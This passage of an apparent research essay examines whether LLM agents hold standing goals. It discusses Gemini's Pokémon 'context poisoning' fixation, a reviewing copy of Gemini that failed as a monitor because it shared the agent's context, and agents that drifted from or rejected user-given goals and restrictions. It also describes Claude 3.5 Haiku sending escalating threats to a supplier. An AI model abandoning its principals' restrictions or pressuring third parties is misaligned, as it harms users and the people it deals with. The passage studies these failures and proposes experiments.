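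*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, gives the clearest example of a false entry becoming an objective. An agent called Gemini Plays Pokémon had a fixed goal in its prompt, to beat *Pokémon Blue*, and also kept its own list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals. The scaffold summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed those summaries again every 1,000 turns.

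In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for Tea, which doesn't exist in the game it was playing. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the wider problem of false information getting into the goals and summaries, where it can take a very long time to remove.

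A second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's progress every 25 turns and was supposed to point out such errors. But it read the same context as the agent, and the report lists it among the causes of these fixations. A checker given the raw game state but none of the agent's summaries might have done better.

The objective of finding Tea is weak evidence for the origin claim, even though nobody gave it to the agent. Its content almost certainly came from what the model had learned about the remakes in training, and it was a subgoal of beating the game. In a later run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind.

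### Too fragile, or too stubborn?

One could conclude from Yue's inbox and the investment fund that goals stored in text are too fragile to count as standing goals. If a few shareholder emails can redirect an agent, or a routine summary can remove its main restriction, then the agent arguably had no lasting aim. On this reading, the apparent goal is only the influence of the most recent text.

A standing goal has to guide behaviour across many calls, but it doesn't have to survive everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks over tens of thousands of tokens, and most newer models ignored the emails altogether. When people abandon resolutions under pressure from colleagues, we don't usually conclude that they never had them. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, even presents persistent, explicit goals as a remedy for drift.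 That is plausible when the goal would otherwise be missing from the context, but less convincing for inherited drift, because those agents drifted with the explicit goal in their context.

The search for Tea supports the opposite reading, that stored text can keep an agent firmly committed to an objective. The same Pokémon agent also pursued sensible objectives for a long time. After losing to the gym leader Misty, it spent more than 24 hours training two of its Pokémon for the rematch, which it won. It could not have done this by reacting only to its latest input.

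The Tea case is weaker evidence for the influence of stored text than it first appears, though, because the mistaken association was in the model's weights. If someone had erased Tea from every goal and summary, the model might have written it down again the next time it talked to the guard. A cleaner experiment would plant an invented item that appears in no version of the game, then measure how long the agent searches for it and whether deleting the entry ends the search.

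An agent can also be stubborn without pursuing a goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly furious demands every day, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. It could have checked its inventory again and found the goods. The Pokémon agent sometimes walked in and out of a house in case a guard would move. Repeating a useless action suggests that the model is continuing a pattern. When the agent trained for Misty, by contrast, it found a new way to reach its goal after the old one had failed.

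Even the agent that searched for Tea may have kept its original goal and had a false belief about how to achieve it, like Twin Otto walking to the wrong street. Sonnet's vending-machine agent, by contrast, rejected its mission outright.

The amount of context supporting an objective may help explain why some objectives are easily lost and others persist. Yue gave her restriction once, in a conversation that came to consist mostly of emails. False information about the Pokémon game could appear in the goals, in the summaries and in the actions based on them. GPT-4o-mini's history contained dozens of examples of the wrong investment but only one statement of the right goal. Support in the context can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 returned to the stated goal from the same history that led Qwen3-235B away from it. An experiment could separate the influence of the context from that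 of the model by keeping the context length constant, varying how many times the context states the goal and how many past actions contradict it, and finding the point at which each model abandons the goal.
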